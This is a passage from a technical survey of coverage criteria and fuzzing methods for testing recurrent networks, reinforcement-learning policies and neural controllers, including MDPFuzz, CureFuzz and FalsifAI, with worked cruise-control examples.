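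Kim and colleagues measured how much the order of test images affects the score by shuffling the images 20 times for each of three image classifiers on two datasets. The lowest score was 0.84% to 10.42% below the highest, depending on the network and dataset. A team comparing two test suites could mistake a difference of that size for a real improvement.

NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can see that a score has gone up but not how much is left to cover. Yuan and colleagues accept this and advise developers to raise the score as high as they can.

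NLC also loses information by adding everything into one number. In all the cases Kim and colleagues examined, the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the rest of the network hardly affected the score. They also describe two sets of three neurons that get the same NLC score despite having different covariances. Every neuron in both sets has a variance of 4. In one set, the first and second neurons have a covariance of 1, as do the second and third. In the other, the only nonzero covariance is 2, between the first and third neurons.

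Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which is 56 for one set and 48 for the other. They acknowledge that this wouldn't fix the three main problems. The determinant is also 0 whenever one neuron in the layer never changes, however much the others do. This could easily happen in a controller whose emergency unit stays off during normal driving.

They also object to how researchers judge a criterion. Yuan and colleagues had assumed that a test set that can reveal more faults should have higher coverage, but a handful of extreme cases may reveal many faults while leaving most of the network's behavior untested. Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that images altered without changing any prediction make weaker tests than ordinary images. When Kim and colleagues made 101 faulty versions of a classifier, the ordinary images detected 44 of them and the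 altered images detected 46, a small difference but enough to question the assumption.

### The three properties in recurrent networks

The criteria designed for recurrent networks mostly do well by this standard, because they measure coverage by marking off items on a list. The next table assumes that the tester fixes any grid, scale or threshold before testing.

| Criterion | Adding tests can't lower it | Same in any order | Has a maximum |
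|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStellar's state and transition coverage | yes | yes | yes |
| testRNN and RNN-Test, runs of fixed length | yes | yes | yes |
| The same criteria with separate items for each step, runs of varying length | no | yes | yes |
| NLC as defined | no | yes | no |
| NLC updated only when it rises | yes | no | no |

The third row shows the run-length problem, which unrolling also has. If 50-step drives have met 40 of the 50 step-wise conditions and the tester adds a 600-step drive that meets 200 more, the total grows to 600 conditions and coverage drops from 80% to 40%. Fixing the maximum length in advance or using a criterion without step numbers avoids the drop.

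When DeepCover creates new clusters for unfamiliar hidden states, the number of clusters can depend on the order in which the states arrive. For example, if a cluster includes every state within a distance of 1 from the state that started it, three new states at 0, 0.6 and 1.2 on a line all fit in one cluster when the state at 0.6 comes first. But if the state at 0 comes first, the state at 1.2 needs its own cluster.

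A coverage criterion that doesn't depend on test order can still appear to if the tester doesn't reset an LSTM's hidden state between drives, because shuffling the drives then changes the tests themselves.

These properties make a score easier to interpret, but they don't make a criterion useful. Line coverage of a neural network's code has all three, but a single input can bring it to 100%.

### A good guide can be a bad score

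Kim and colleagues accept that NLC could still help to guide a search, which doesn't need a maximum. The experiments in *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) also suggest that it could. They compared seven guides on four image classifiers, with three ways of choosing which image to alter next, for a total of 84 searches.

The fastest guide, LSCD, uses the outputs of the network's final layer to measure the average distance of the test images from the center of their class. Adding an easy image can lower this average, and the average has no fixed maximum. LSCD still worked as well as the other guides. On the classifier with the most classes, the search guided by LSCD reached 79.8% k-multisection coverage, compared with 75.8% for the search guided by k-multisection coverage itself.

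The searches differed far more in running time than in results. Those guided by LSCD took about two hours on average. Those guided by neuron coverage took almost nine times as long, and those guided by k-multisection coverage took more than two days. Vekariya and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on the failures from each search and tested them on failures from the others. Average accuracy rose from about 3% to 80%, with little difference between guides. But every search used a guide, so the study doesn't show whether any of them was better than choosing images at random.

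### Knowing when to stop

Of the uses of coverage, deciding when to stop testing requires the strongest evidence but has the least. In their 2025 survey, Guo and colleagues report no significant correlation between structural coverage and misclassification of natural inputs. The correlations that do appear don't hold reliably across datasets and test suites of different sizes. The survey lists the link between structural coverage and the goals of testing as an open problem. The result for natural inputs is especially relevant to control, because a tester who simulates traffic is usually looking for realistic situations that cause a crash rather than specially designed noise.

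Full coverage can also come too early. Yuan and colleagues report that, with a threshold of 0.2, the training images alone can bring a ResNet classifier of small color photographs to 100% neuron coverage. A team that stopped testing there would have missed all the failures that their random search found on the same kind of network, where almost half of the altered images were failures.

testRNN's criteria are harder to satisfy, but a percentage still needs a failure rate beside it. Huang and colleagues tested two versions of their molecule network until each reached 95% temporal coverage. In one version 37% of the tests failed, and in the other only 1%. They propose using such figures to choose the more robust network, which is sensible if both have had equally thorough tests. To use 95% as a stopping rule, a team would also have to show that the failure rate at that point predicts the failure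 rate in use.

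## 2020 to 2026: coverage for reinforcement-learning policies

A reinforcement-learning policy earns a reward at each step, and the total over an episode (one run from start to finish) measures how well it did. *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues, 2020) compared this total with neuron coverage in Mountain Car, a standard exercise. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to climb straight out, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. It loses a point at every step, gains 10 for reaching the top and has at most 200 steps.

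Both policies in the study were deep Q-networks with no hidden state. They estimate the long-term reward of each possible action and choose the action with the highest estimate. Model B receives only the car's current position and speed. Model A also receives the previous position and speed, which gives it an input window of two observations.

Write λ(n, i, e) = 1 if neuron n is active at step i of episode e, and 0 otherwise. The study's two main measures are

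$$\text{NC}(i,e)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}\lambda(n,i,e)}{|N|},\qquad \text{CNC}=\frac{|\{n\in N:\lambda(n,i,e)=1\text{ at some step so far}\}|}{|N|}.$$

The first measures coverage at a single time step. The second accumulates coverage over steps and episodes, which makes it ordinary neuron coverage with every time step treated as a test. Trujillo and colleagues also computed both for each layer separately.

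During training, cumulative coverage averaged 95% for Model A and 86% for Model B, but in the test episodes Model A reached the top only 42% of the time, compared with 77% for Model B. The correlation between snapshot coverage and reward was –0.06 for Model A and –0.56 for Model B. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that neuron coverage isn't enough to judge such a network.

The negative correlation with reward could make coverage useful to testers, because they look for failures, and failures in Mountain Car have low rewards. A simpler explanation for the correlation is that the policy changes during training. Early on, it acts almost at random, which takes it through many situations and earns little reward. Later it settles into a routine that works. If the correlations span whole training runs, as the plots suggest, training time alone could produce them. The comparison would then also be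 between different versions of the policy, because the network's weights change during training.

Trujillo and colleagues call their study preliminary. It examines one task and two networks, and they don't give the threshold above which a neuron counts as active. The study shows that a policy can have high coverage in training and still drive badly, but it doesn't show whether tests with higher coverage find more failures in a finished policy.

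### Counting situations instead of neurons

Other researchers measured coverage of the situations a policy encounters. In this literature, "state" means a description of the situation, such as a car's position and speed, not a network's hidden state.

Kusari (2020), in *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure called Approximate Pseudo-Coverage. It collects the states from a batch of training episodes and uses t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar points close together, to place them on a two-dimensional map. It then lays a grid over the map and calculates

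$$\text{APC}=\frac{\text{occupied cells}}{\text{all cells}}.$$

The algorithm repeats this for each batch and adds the newly occupied cells to the earlier ones. This is questionable because t-SNE computes a new map each time, so the same states can land in different cells in the next batch and appear new.

Kusari also used the idea to choose where training episodes start, taking some starts from unexplored regions and others from near the start with the highest reward so far. On Cart Pole, in which a policy balances a pole on a moving cart, this raised coverage by 19.5% and reward per episode by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes, averaged over 50 runs. However, the share of exploratory starts shrank by 0.2% per episode, so by the end about 86% of episodes began near the most rewarding start. The higher reward may partly reflect easier starts.

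The survey by Guo and colleagues describes six criteria that Ying Shi, Beibei Yin and Zheng Zheng published in 2024. They are based on the ranges of states and actions that the policy explored in training:

- State boundary coverage measures whether tests reach the edges of the state range.
- k-multisection state coverage divides that range into equal sections and measures the share that the tests reach.
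- Action boundary coverage and k-multisection action coverage do the same for actions.
- State-action coverage is the share of all possible state-action pairs that occur in the tests.
- Optimized state coverage counts sections of single state variables, or combinations of sections of two or more variables.

Suppose that in training a cruise controller encountered gaps from 0 to 120 m and speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, and issued commands from –3 to 3 m/s², and that we divide each range into three equal sections. The table shows five moments, three seconds apart, as the car approaches another car traveling at a steady 18 m/s.

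| Gap (m) | Speed (m/s) | Command (m/s²) | Sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 28 | 0 | long, fast, hold |
| 70 | 28 | –2 | medium, fast, brake |
| 49 | 22 | –2 | medium, fast, brake |
| 46 | 16 | 0 | medium, medium, hold |
| 52 | 16 | 2 | medium, medium, accelerate |

This short drive covers all three action sections and four of the six sections of gap and speed. It covers only three of the nine combinations of gap and speed, and four of the 27 combinations of gap, speed and action. It reaches none of the boundaries.

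Complete state-action coverage would be alarming here because, to achieve it, the controller would have to accelerate hard at high speed with a short gap. A tester can't tell from the percentage alone whether a missing pair reflects incomplete testing or an action that a good controller never takes.

Grids also grow quickly with the number of variables. BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, observes 24 numbers at each step. Dividing the range of each number into ten sections produces a full grid of 10²⁴ cells. Optimized state coverage can count only pairs of variables, which reduces the total to 27,600 items.

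### MDPFuzz: searching for unfamiliar runs

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) avoided the grid by estimating how unfamiliar a whole run is. The tool changes only the starting situation, such as the positions of the cars, and then lets the policy act. A run fails if it ends in a crash, for example a collision or a fall.

In 1,000 simulated drives of ten seconds each, a driving policy was forced to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. No drive ended in a collision when one frame in a hundred was altered, and only 11.5% did when half were. A test that counts every odd steering angle as a failure would therefore raise many false alarms, so there was good reason to judge whole runs instead.

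To measure how familiar a run is, the tool estimates its probability density from earlier runs. For a run through states $s_0$ to $s_{M-1}$, the density is

$$p(s_0)\cdot\frac{p(s_0,s_1)}{p(s_0)}\cdot\frac{p(s_1,s_2)}{p(s_1)}\cdots\frac{p(s_{M-2},s_{M-1})}{p(s_{M-2})}.$$

Two Gaussian mixture models, which approximate a distribution as a sum of bell curves, estimate the densities of single states and of consecutive pairs of states. A low density for a run means the run is unfamiliar, or "fresh". The tool keeps a new starting state for further changes if its run is fresh or earns less reward than the run from the original starting state. It is more likely to alter starting states where a small change greatly affects the reward.

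Pang and colleagues chose not to use neuron coverage, partly because existing criteria are applied to inputs one at a time, while a policy responds to a series of inputs. Their tool also doesn't need access to the network's internals.

They tested five policies for 12 hours each, including two that drive in the CARLA simulator and one based on ACAS Xu, a system that keeps aircraft from colliding. The tool found an average of 81 to 162 crashes per policy, and fewer without the freshness measure. On ACAS Xu, the search without this measure nearly stopped finding crashes after four hours, whereas the full tool found 37 more in the remaining eight.

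### The replication

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) reports serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In Coop Navi, a game in which several agents must reach landmarks without colliding, the tool stored the final situation of each run instead of the starting one, so it altered situations in which the game was already over. The code for the version without freshness was available only for BipedalWalker, where it still spent time calculating freshness and then ignored the result.

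After repairing the code, Mazouni and Gotlieb repeated the experiment on four tasks. On every task except CARLA, the version without freshness found more failures, partly because it could run more tests in the same time.

They then rewrote both versions from scratch and gave each 5,000 tests per task, so speed no longer mattered. On all seven tasks, the version without freshness found at least as many failures as the full tool, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more on CARLA. Both versions beat random testing on every task except Lunar Lander, where all three methods did about equally well. Guidance from rewards and sensitivity to small changes therefore seems to help, while freshness adds nothing or makes the results worse.

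Poor settings probably don't explain this. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of two settings and three values for the freshness threshold, and none made the measure useful. They noticed that most densities were close to either zero or infinity, which tends to happen when many factors are multiplied. If the factors in the formula average 0.9, their product over 100 steps is about 0.00003, and if they average 1.1, it is almost 14,000. The outcome may depend more on small errors in the estimated densities and on the length of the run than on whether the policy did anything new.

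### Network coverage and curiosity

Wan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*, report that their tool DRLFuzz generated 60% more failures than random search, and that these failures were 4.6% to 14.1% more diverse, measured by their average distance from one another. Unlike MDPFuzz, DRLFuzz uses information from inside the network. According to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026), it also follows the network's gradient when it alters tests. The comparison with random search therefore can't separate the benefit of coverage from that of the gradient.

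He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, measure novelty in a cheaper way. Their tool, CureFuzz, uses two small neural networks. The first, G, has random weights that never change. The second, P, learns to imitate the first on the states that tests have visited. P makes small errors on familiar states and usually larger ones on unfamiliar states, so the novelty of a run with M states is

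$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\lVert G(s_t)-P(s_t)\rVert^2.$$

The tool chooses which starting situation to alter next based on a combination of novelty, low reward and sensitivity to small changes. G-Model, the third tool, trains a generative model to produce starting situations. The table gives the average number of crashes in 12 hours over five repetitions.

| Policy | MDPFuzz | G-Model | CureFuzz |
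|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 158 | 295 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 86 | 113 | 181 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 138 | 268 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 185 | 85 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 281 | 658 |

CureFuzz found the most crashes on four of the five policies. But the comparison left out random testing and the version of MDPFuzz without freshness, which had done better than the full MDPFuzz. It also used a fixed time limit, which favors fast tools. On ACAS Xu, measuring novelty took CureFuzz 0.005 seconds and MDPFuzz 0.231 seconds.

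He and colleagues also measured state coverage on a grid. With each variable divided into five sections, CureFuzz covered nearly three times as many cells as G-Model in Coop Navi, but found fewer than half as many crashes. G-Model concentrated on starting positions near the edge of the playing area, where many of the crashes were.

Testers learn very little about Coop Navi from coverage on the finest grid, which has 100 sections per variable. MDPFuzz's coverage there was 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. If the grid has 12 dimensions, the number Mazouni and Gotlieb give for the game's initial states, this is about 500,000 cells. In their original experiment, Pang and colleagues ran about 531,000 tests of this game in 12 hours. Almost every test may therefore have landed in its own cell, in which case coverage would be little more than a count of the tests.

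Grids are more useful for checking whether failures repeat. On ACAS Xu, CureFuzz found 268 crashes and MDPFuzz found 183, but these fell into only 17 and 9 cells on the finest grid. If each cell counts as one kind of crash, CureFuzz found eight more kinds than MDPFuzz, compared with 85 more crashes. The result can depend heavily on the grid. For the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning, CureFuzz found 10 kinds of crash to MDPFuzz's 9 on the coarsest grid, and 89 to 30 on the finest.

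### Starting where the task is hard

Lin and colleagues take a more direct approach, which they call failure-based testing. The tester first marks the starting states they expect to be hardest, such as a fast-moving cart in Cart Pole. The tool then spreads its tests evenly over all possible starting states, but gives priority to the marked region. It doesn't use rewards, observations or anything from inside the network.

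The trained policies failed in only 56 to 226 of 100,000 random tests. The table shows how many tests each method needed to find a first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. In Humanoid, a simulated robot with arms and legs has to walk without falling.

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-based | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
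| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |
| Quality-diversity | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Random testing was faster than MDPFuzz and CureFuzz on the first two tasks. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns the same reward, so reward cannot guide a search toward failures. In Mountain Car, low-reward runs surround the failures, which helps explain MDPFuzz's excellent result there.

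That result is less impressive with the preparation included, because MDPFuzz and CureFuzz each received 2,000 successful runs before the count began. With those runs added, MDPFuzz's total on Mountain Car is about 2,100, close to the figure for random testing. For Humanoid, Lin and colleagues had to switch off MDPFuzz's freshness measure because it took 553 seconds to analyze a single test.

Quality-diversity search, which Mazouni and colleagues had applied to policies in separate work, looks for failures that involve different kinds of behavior. In these experiments it found many failures, but its tests clustered in small areas and it missed one group of failures in Cart Pole. After finding a failure, it concentrated on altering that test, which yields many failures but is a poor way to check whether other kinds exist. This strategy scores well on the total failure counts used in most earlier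 studies, but not on the first-failure measure.

Failure-based testing depends on the tester's guess about which situations are hard. For Mountain Car, Lin and colleagues marked the bottom of the valley as hard, but the failures were some distance to the right of it. The method still beat random testing, probably because it also spreads its tests widely. Their comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the even spread from that of the guess. For a cruise controller, an engineer might mark sudden braking by the car ahead, but a fault that appears only after a minute of uneventful driving would be harder to guess.

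### The same observation with a different memory

For a policy with memory, tests can cover every observation and still miss some situations, because the action also depends on the hidden state. Suppose the cruise controller with the latch observes a 70-meter gap and a speed of 20 meters per second. It should accelerate if there has been no alarm, but stay slow if there has been an alarm and no reset. Both cases fall in the same cell of a grid over gap and speed, so a test of either case covers the cell.

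State-action coverage can distinguish these two cases because the actions differ, but it misses differences that show up later. With integral windup, for example, the observation and action can be identical five seconds and sixty seconds into a hold, and only the running sum in the controller's memory differs.

The novelty measures have the same weakness. MDPFuzz's formula assumes that the next state depends only on the current one. This assumption fails for an LSTM policy if the "state" contains only observations, because the controller's memory also affects what happens next. CureFuzz averages over single states, so with its two networks fixed, the same states visited in a different order get the same score, even though the order can matter to a controller with a latch.

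None of these studies reports testing an LSTM policy. The closest is Trujillo and colleagues' Model A, which uses a window of two observations. It is therefore unclear how well these methods would work on an LSTM controller.

A tester with access to the network could add the hidden state to what the tool records. For example, pairing the nine combinations of gap and speed above with 25 clusters of hidden states, as in DeepCover's experiments, would give 225 pairs to cover. CureFuzz's two networks could take both the observation and the hidden state as input. The tool could then detect a familiar traffic situation paired with an unfamiliar hidden state, but it would also react to changes in the hidden state that do not affect driving.

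The tests would also have to last long enough. MDPFuzz ran the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning for 100 frames at a time, or ten seconds at ten frames per second. If an LSTM's hidden state is reset at the start of each run, a ten-second run can't produce the memory of a one-minute hold, whatever the starting traffic. The tester could run longer drives, or save the hidden state and the traffic situation together during a long drive and start short tests from there.

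## 2021 to 2026: coverage over time for neural controllers in a closed loop

The search tools for reinforcement-learning policies check whether a run ends in a crash, and use only the reward to estimate how close it came to one. Control engineers use another method, falsification, which measures closeness directly. The tester writes a safety rule in a formal language, and a formula is used to calculate how far each simulated run was from violating the rule. A search algorithm then varies the input signal until this number falls below zero. In 2021 researchers began adding coverage of a neural controller's internals to this search.

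### From a safety rule to a number

The formal language is usually signal temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇), each over an interval of time. *Benchmarks*, a web page describing several neural control systems for use in testing, adds a speed limit to the distance rule for cruise control, where v is the car's own speed:

$$\square_{[0,50]}\big(\text{gap}\ge 10+1.4\,v\ \text{ and }\ v\le 30\big).$$

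For 50 seconds, the car must keep its distance and must not exceed 30 meters per second. The search varies the input signal, which is the acceleration of the car ahead.

The number is the run's specification robustness. Each comparison has a margin. "And" takes the smaller of two margins and "always" takes the smallest over time, so

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le 50}\ \min\big(\text{gap}(t)-10-1.4\,v(t),\ \ 30-v(t)\big).$$

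A negative value means that the run violated the rule. Here are four moments from a run; a real calculation uses every step.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Own speed (m/s) | Gap margin | Speed margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 28 | 10.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 54 | 29 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 52 | 28.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 56 | 27 | 8.2 | 3.0 |

The smallest margin is 1.0, so the robustness is 1.0. If the car ahead brakes harder and the gap at 20 seconds is 49 meters instead of 52, the gap margin there is –0.9. The robustness is then –0.9, and the search has succeeded.

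A second rule on the same page allows for recovery. Whenever the gap is less than 12 + 1.4v, it must be back above that distance within five seconds. The "eventually" operator takes the largest margin in its interval, so the robustness depends on the five-second interval whose largest margin is lowest. If the margin, sampled once a second, is –1, –2, –3, –2, –1 and –0.5, the robustness is –0.5, even though the car was 3 meters short at one point.

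### How the search gets stuck

*Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a common search algorithm, simulated annealing. The algorithm starts from a random input signal, changes it slightly and runs the system again. If the robustness falls, it keeps the change. If the robustness rises by an amount d, it keeps the change with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where the temperature T decreases during the search. A rise from 1.0 to 1.5 has a 61% chance of acceptance when T is 1, but only 0.7% when T is 0.1. Late in the search, the algorithm therefore keeps almost only changes that lower the robustness.

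Searching for ever lower robustness works if that leads to the failures. Suppose that steady braking by the car ahead brings the robustness no lower than 0.3, while stop-and-go traffic can bring it below zero. To get from one pattern to the other, the search may have to pass through drives with a robustness of 3 or 4, which it has learned to avoid. Restarting from a new random signal helps, but the new search can still end up at the same minimum.

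Taking the minimum also hides progress. In the run above, the speed margin sets the robustness, so a change that cuts the gap margin at 20 seconds from 2.1 to 1.1 leaves the robustness at 1.0, and the search gets no signal that it has moved closer to a collision. The minimum also compares meters with meters per second, which makes the choice of units matter more than it should. Shi and colleagues point out that once the search finds a way to break one part of a combined rule, it tends to break that part repeatedly and neglect the others.

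A controller with memory adds another difficulty, because the fault appears only if a latch holds the car below its chosen speed for long enough. During the hold, the gap to the car ahead tends to grow, and nothing looks dangerous. A drive with a long hold can have the same robustness as a drive with none, because the smallest margin comes from some other moment. Robustness therefore doesn't guide the search toward longer holds.

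### Eight criteria in three groups

*Time-Aware Coverage Criteria for Testing of AI-Enabled Hybrid Control Systems*, a short paper from 2021, proposed four coverage criteria to direct the search to new areas. In preliminary experiments on cruise control, the criteria raised the search's success rate. In the full version, *FalsifAI* (2023), Zhang, Lyu and colleagues extended the set to eight. They argue that robustness depends only on the system's output, so it doesn't measure how much of the controller's behavior over time the search has explored.

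Each criterion is a condition on one neuron's output during a run, and coverage is the share of neurons that meet the condition in at least one test. The definitions below follow the formal versions Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) adapted for a later tool. In them, o(t) is the neuron's output, h is a threshold and Δ is a length of time.

The two instant criteria ask for a single moment. The neuron's output must exceed h, or the neuron must be among the k most active in its layer. These are ordinary neuron coverage and top-k coverage, with every time step as a test. The two interval criteria ask for the same conditions without a break for a time Δ. For the threshold version, there must be a time t with

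$$o(t')>h\quad\text{for all } t'\in[t,\,t+\Delta].$$

The four differential criteria concern change. A positive jump needs two moments $t_1<t_2$, no more than Δ apart, with

$$o(t_2)-o(t_1)>h,$$

and a negative jump needs a fall of the same size. A steady rise needs the output to go up throughout an interval of length Δ, however slightly, and a steady fall needs it to go down throughout.

To see how they differ, take a neuron whose output changes like this:

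| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Suppose that h is 0.5, Δ is one second and k is 1, and that another neuron in the layer stays at 0.75 while the rest are near 0.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instant, threshold | yes | 0.8 at 1 s |
| Instant, top-k | yes | highest in its layer at 1 s |
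| Interval, threshold | yes | above 0.5 from 1 s to 3 s |
| Interval, top-k | no | second at 1.5 s and from 2.5 s on |
| Positive jump | yes | up by 0.6 between 0.5 s and 1 s |
| Negative jump | no | never down by more than 0.35 within a second |
| Steady rise | no | never up for a whole second |
| Steady fall | yes | down from 2 s to 3.5 s |

If the same curve were reversed in time, the first four answers would stay the same and the last four would swap in pairs. So only the differential criteria depend on order, which ordinary neuron coverage ignores. The interval criteria capture duration, but only up to Δ.

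### Two loops

Lyu (2023), in *Towards Building Reliable AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes FalsifAI's search as two loops. The outer loop explores by generating input signals, running the closed loop on each and looking for signals that raise coverage under the chosen criterion. The inner loop exploits those signals by making small changes to them to reduce robustness, as in ordinary falsification. According to Guo and colleagues, a queue connects the two loops and prioritizes signals that add coverage. The search ends when a run has negative robustness.

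The tool uses coverage only to choose where the next downhill search begins. If a signal makes a neuron jump for the first time, the tool searches near that signal, even if its robustness is 4 and another signal's is 0.3.

### What the evaluation found

Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on three systems: adaptive cruise control, a fuel controller for a car engine, and a converter that changes one direct-current voltage to another. The experiments covered six rules and 18 neural controllers and took more than 12,000 runs.

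Zhang and colleagues compared FalsifAI with Breach and S-TaLiRo, two established falsification tools, and with a search guided by coverage of the input space instead of the network. Lyu charts the results for six cruise controllers, counting successes out of 30 attempts. FalsifAI did significantly better than Breach and S-TaLiRo. Lyu describes its performance against the search guided by input coverage as "close to or better". Zhang and colleagues say it was not always better, but still conclude that the eight criteria guide the search better than input coverage does.

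Comparing FalsifAI with input coverage matters more than comparing it with Breach and S-TaLiRo. Those two tools have no outer loop that spreads the search by coverage, so FalsifAI's better results mostly show that spreading the search helps. Input coverage also spreads the search, but without measuring anything inside the network. If input coverage provides most of the benefit, neuron coverage adds fairly little, and a tester would want to know on which systems it adds anything.

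Results for Mosaic, a tool that builds an abstract model of the system and uses it to find suspicious regions, raise the same doubt. *rq3 falsification*, a page from the Mosaic project, reports that the tool did best on 13 of 16 falsification problems and was strictly better than all three alternatives on nine. But one alternative, a version of Mosaic that replaced the model with random exploration before the usual downhill search, beat the full tool on some problems. The developers suggest that Mosaic spent too long looking for suspicious regions. In another case, Breach won by a single failure.

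### Where the history was

None of FalsifAI's 18 controllers appears to have been recurrent. Zhang and colleagues define the controller's action as

$$c(t)=C\big(y(t),u(t)\big),$$

where y is the state of the plant and u the external input, both at the current moment. There is no place in this formula for a hidden state. *Benchmarks* reuses FalsifAI's fuel-control network, follows its training method for other systems and shows feed-forward networks throughout. Lyu and colleagues cite *FalsifAI* among the work they follow in restricting themselves to fully connected networks. Zhang and colleagues leave other types of network to future work.

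The criteria therefore covered the plant's history. A neuron that responds to a closing gap stays active for as long as the gap keeps closing, and its activation jumps if the readings jump. The interval and differential criteria describe the plant's motion through its effect on the network's activations. This may be why input coverage performed so well in comparison, since in a simulation with a fixed starting point the input signal determines everything the plant does.

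So we also can't tell from the evaluation how the criteria would perform on an LSTM, where a unit can stay active after the readings that activated it have stopped.

### Would they catch the latch faults?

A tester could easily apply these definitions to each entry of the LSTM's cell state or output, or to its gates. The interval criteria look especially suitable because a memory is a value that persists.

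As with RNN-Test, a unit that signals an emergency with negative values never exceeds a positive threshold. The differential criteria avoid this problem if the tester uses them in pairs, because reversing a unit's sign turns its rises into falls.

The latch controller, which has an alarm unit and a latch that keeps the car slow until a reset, is a harder test. Negative jumps improve on neuron coverage and its unrolled version here, because covering them fully requires the latch to release and the other two criteria do not. If the controller ignores the reset button, that jump stays uncovered however many tests the team runs, and the team has to ask why. Checking the safety rule would not reveal the fault, because a car that stays slow forever still keeps a safe distance.

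The other fault, a latch that releases by itself after two quiet steps, can still go undetected. Suppose the alarm sounds for a little over a second and stops just as the driver presses the reset. Both units exceed the threshold, stay above it for a second, jump up and jump down, which fully covers four of the eight criteria. Of the others, steady rises and falls are impossible for units with only two values, and top-k means little in a layer of two. Yet the faulty controller passes, because the alarm held the latch on the whole time and the test never checked whether it would stay on without the alarm.

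The test must include a second in which the latch is on and the alarm unit is off. A tester could require this by applying the interval criteria to pairs of units, with one active while the other is inactive. A layer of 128 units has 16,256 such ordered pairs, which is many but may still be manageable. In a trained LSTM, the latch might be spread over several units, and then no single pair would isolate it.

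Whether the criteria would catch integral windup depends on the settings. If a unit stores the running sum, its value rises by 5 every second of the hold, so a one-second hold already satisfies the steady-rise criterion. The sum drops back to 0 when the latch next turns on, so a large threshold for negative jumps helps expose the windup. With a threshold of 250, the tests must include a 50-second hold, a release and another alarm, and the release adds 2.5 m/s² of acceleration. With a threshold of 30, 10% of what the sum reaches in a minute, a six-second hold is enough, and the release adds only 0.3 m/s².

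### Which criteria point to the faulty neurons?

In *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, Lyu and colleagues used the same eight criteria to help engineers find which neurons to repair after a failed drive. Their tool, Tactical, analyzes only the part of a failing run before the violation began and records which neurons met a given criterion there.

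It then gives each neuron a suspicion score. The formula that worked best is F / (F + P), where F is the share of failing tests in which the neuron met the criterion and P is the share of passing tests in which it did. A neuron that met the criterion in 18 of 20 failing tests and 24 of 80 passing ones scores 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

To test the tool, Lyu and colleagues started with feed-forward controllers for cruise control, fuel control, a water tank and a steam condenser, each of which passed all 100 of its tests. They changed one to three weights to random values and kept the versions that failed between 10% and 90% of the tests. They used 716 of the resulting 3,504 faulty controllers to choose settings and the other 2,788 to compare the criteria. The table gives simple averages of their results over 12 combinations of controller and rule. Each figure is roughly the share of altered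 neurons that the tool finds, averaged over lists of suspects ranging from one neuron to a fifth of the network.

| Criterion | Average score |
|---|---|
| Positive jump | 0.21 |
| Instant, threshold | 0.20 |
| Steady rise | 0.19 |
| Interval, threshold | 0.19 |
| Instant, top-k | 0.18 |
| Negative jump | 0.18 |
| Interval, top-k | 0.17 |
| Steady fall | 0.17 |
| Random choice | 0.10 |

Every criterion beat random choice on average. In Lyu and colleagues' statistical comparison, positive jumps ranked first and a threshold at a single moment, the idea behind neuron coverage in 2017, ranked second. So taking account of time seems to add very little for feed-forward controllers. On one of the two steam-condenser controllers, most of the criteria did no better than random choice.

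They explain the poor results for falls by saying that a neuron loses influence as its output falls. That makes sense for the networks they tested, but it would be misleading for a latch, where the fall marks the moment the controller loses its record of an obstacle.

Their settings would also need rethinking for an LSTM. They tried Δ values of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds because all four plants change their behavior within about a second, and short intervals mostly did best. For an LSTM, the relevant time is how long its memory lasts, which could be a minute.

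### Cheaper substitutes for the controller

Falsification needs many simulated runs, and Shi and colleagues cite neural controllers that take 4 to 50 times as long to execute as simple linear ones. Their tool, Synthify, therefore imitates the neural controller with a short program made of one or a few linear controllers, and searches for failures using this proxy.

Synthify also handles combined rules differently. In one of its examples, a self-driving car must keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay within 2 meters of the center line. The tool picks one part of the rule at a time instead of taking the minimum of both margins. It usually picks the part that looks most promising, but with a small probability it picks at random, so that a part that is easy to break doesn't take up the whole search. The tool covers the specification, without reference to neurons.

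On eight control systems with reinforcement-learning controllers, Synthify's success rate was 83.5% higher than that of PSY-TaLiRo, a leading falsification tool, for the same number of attempts. Synthify found a first violation 12.8 times as fast, and its violations covered 137.7% more parts of the rules.

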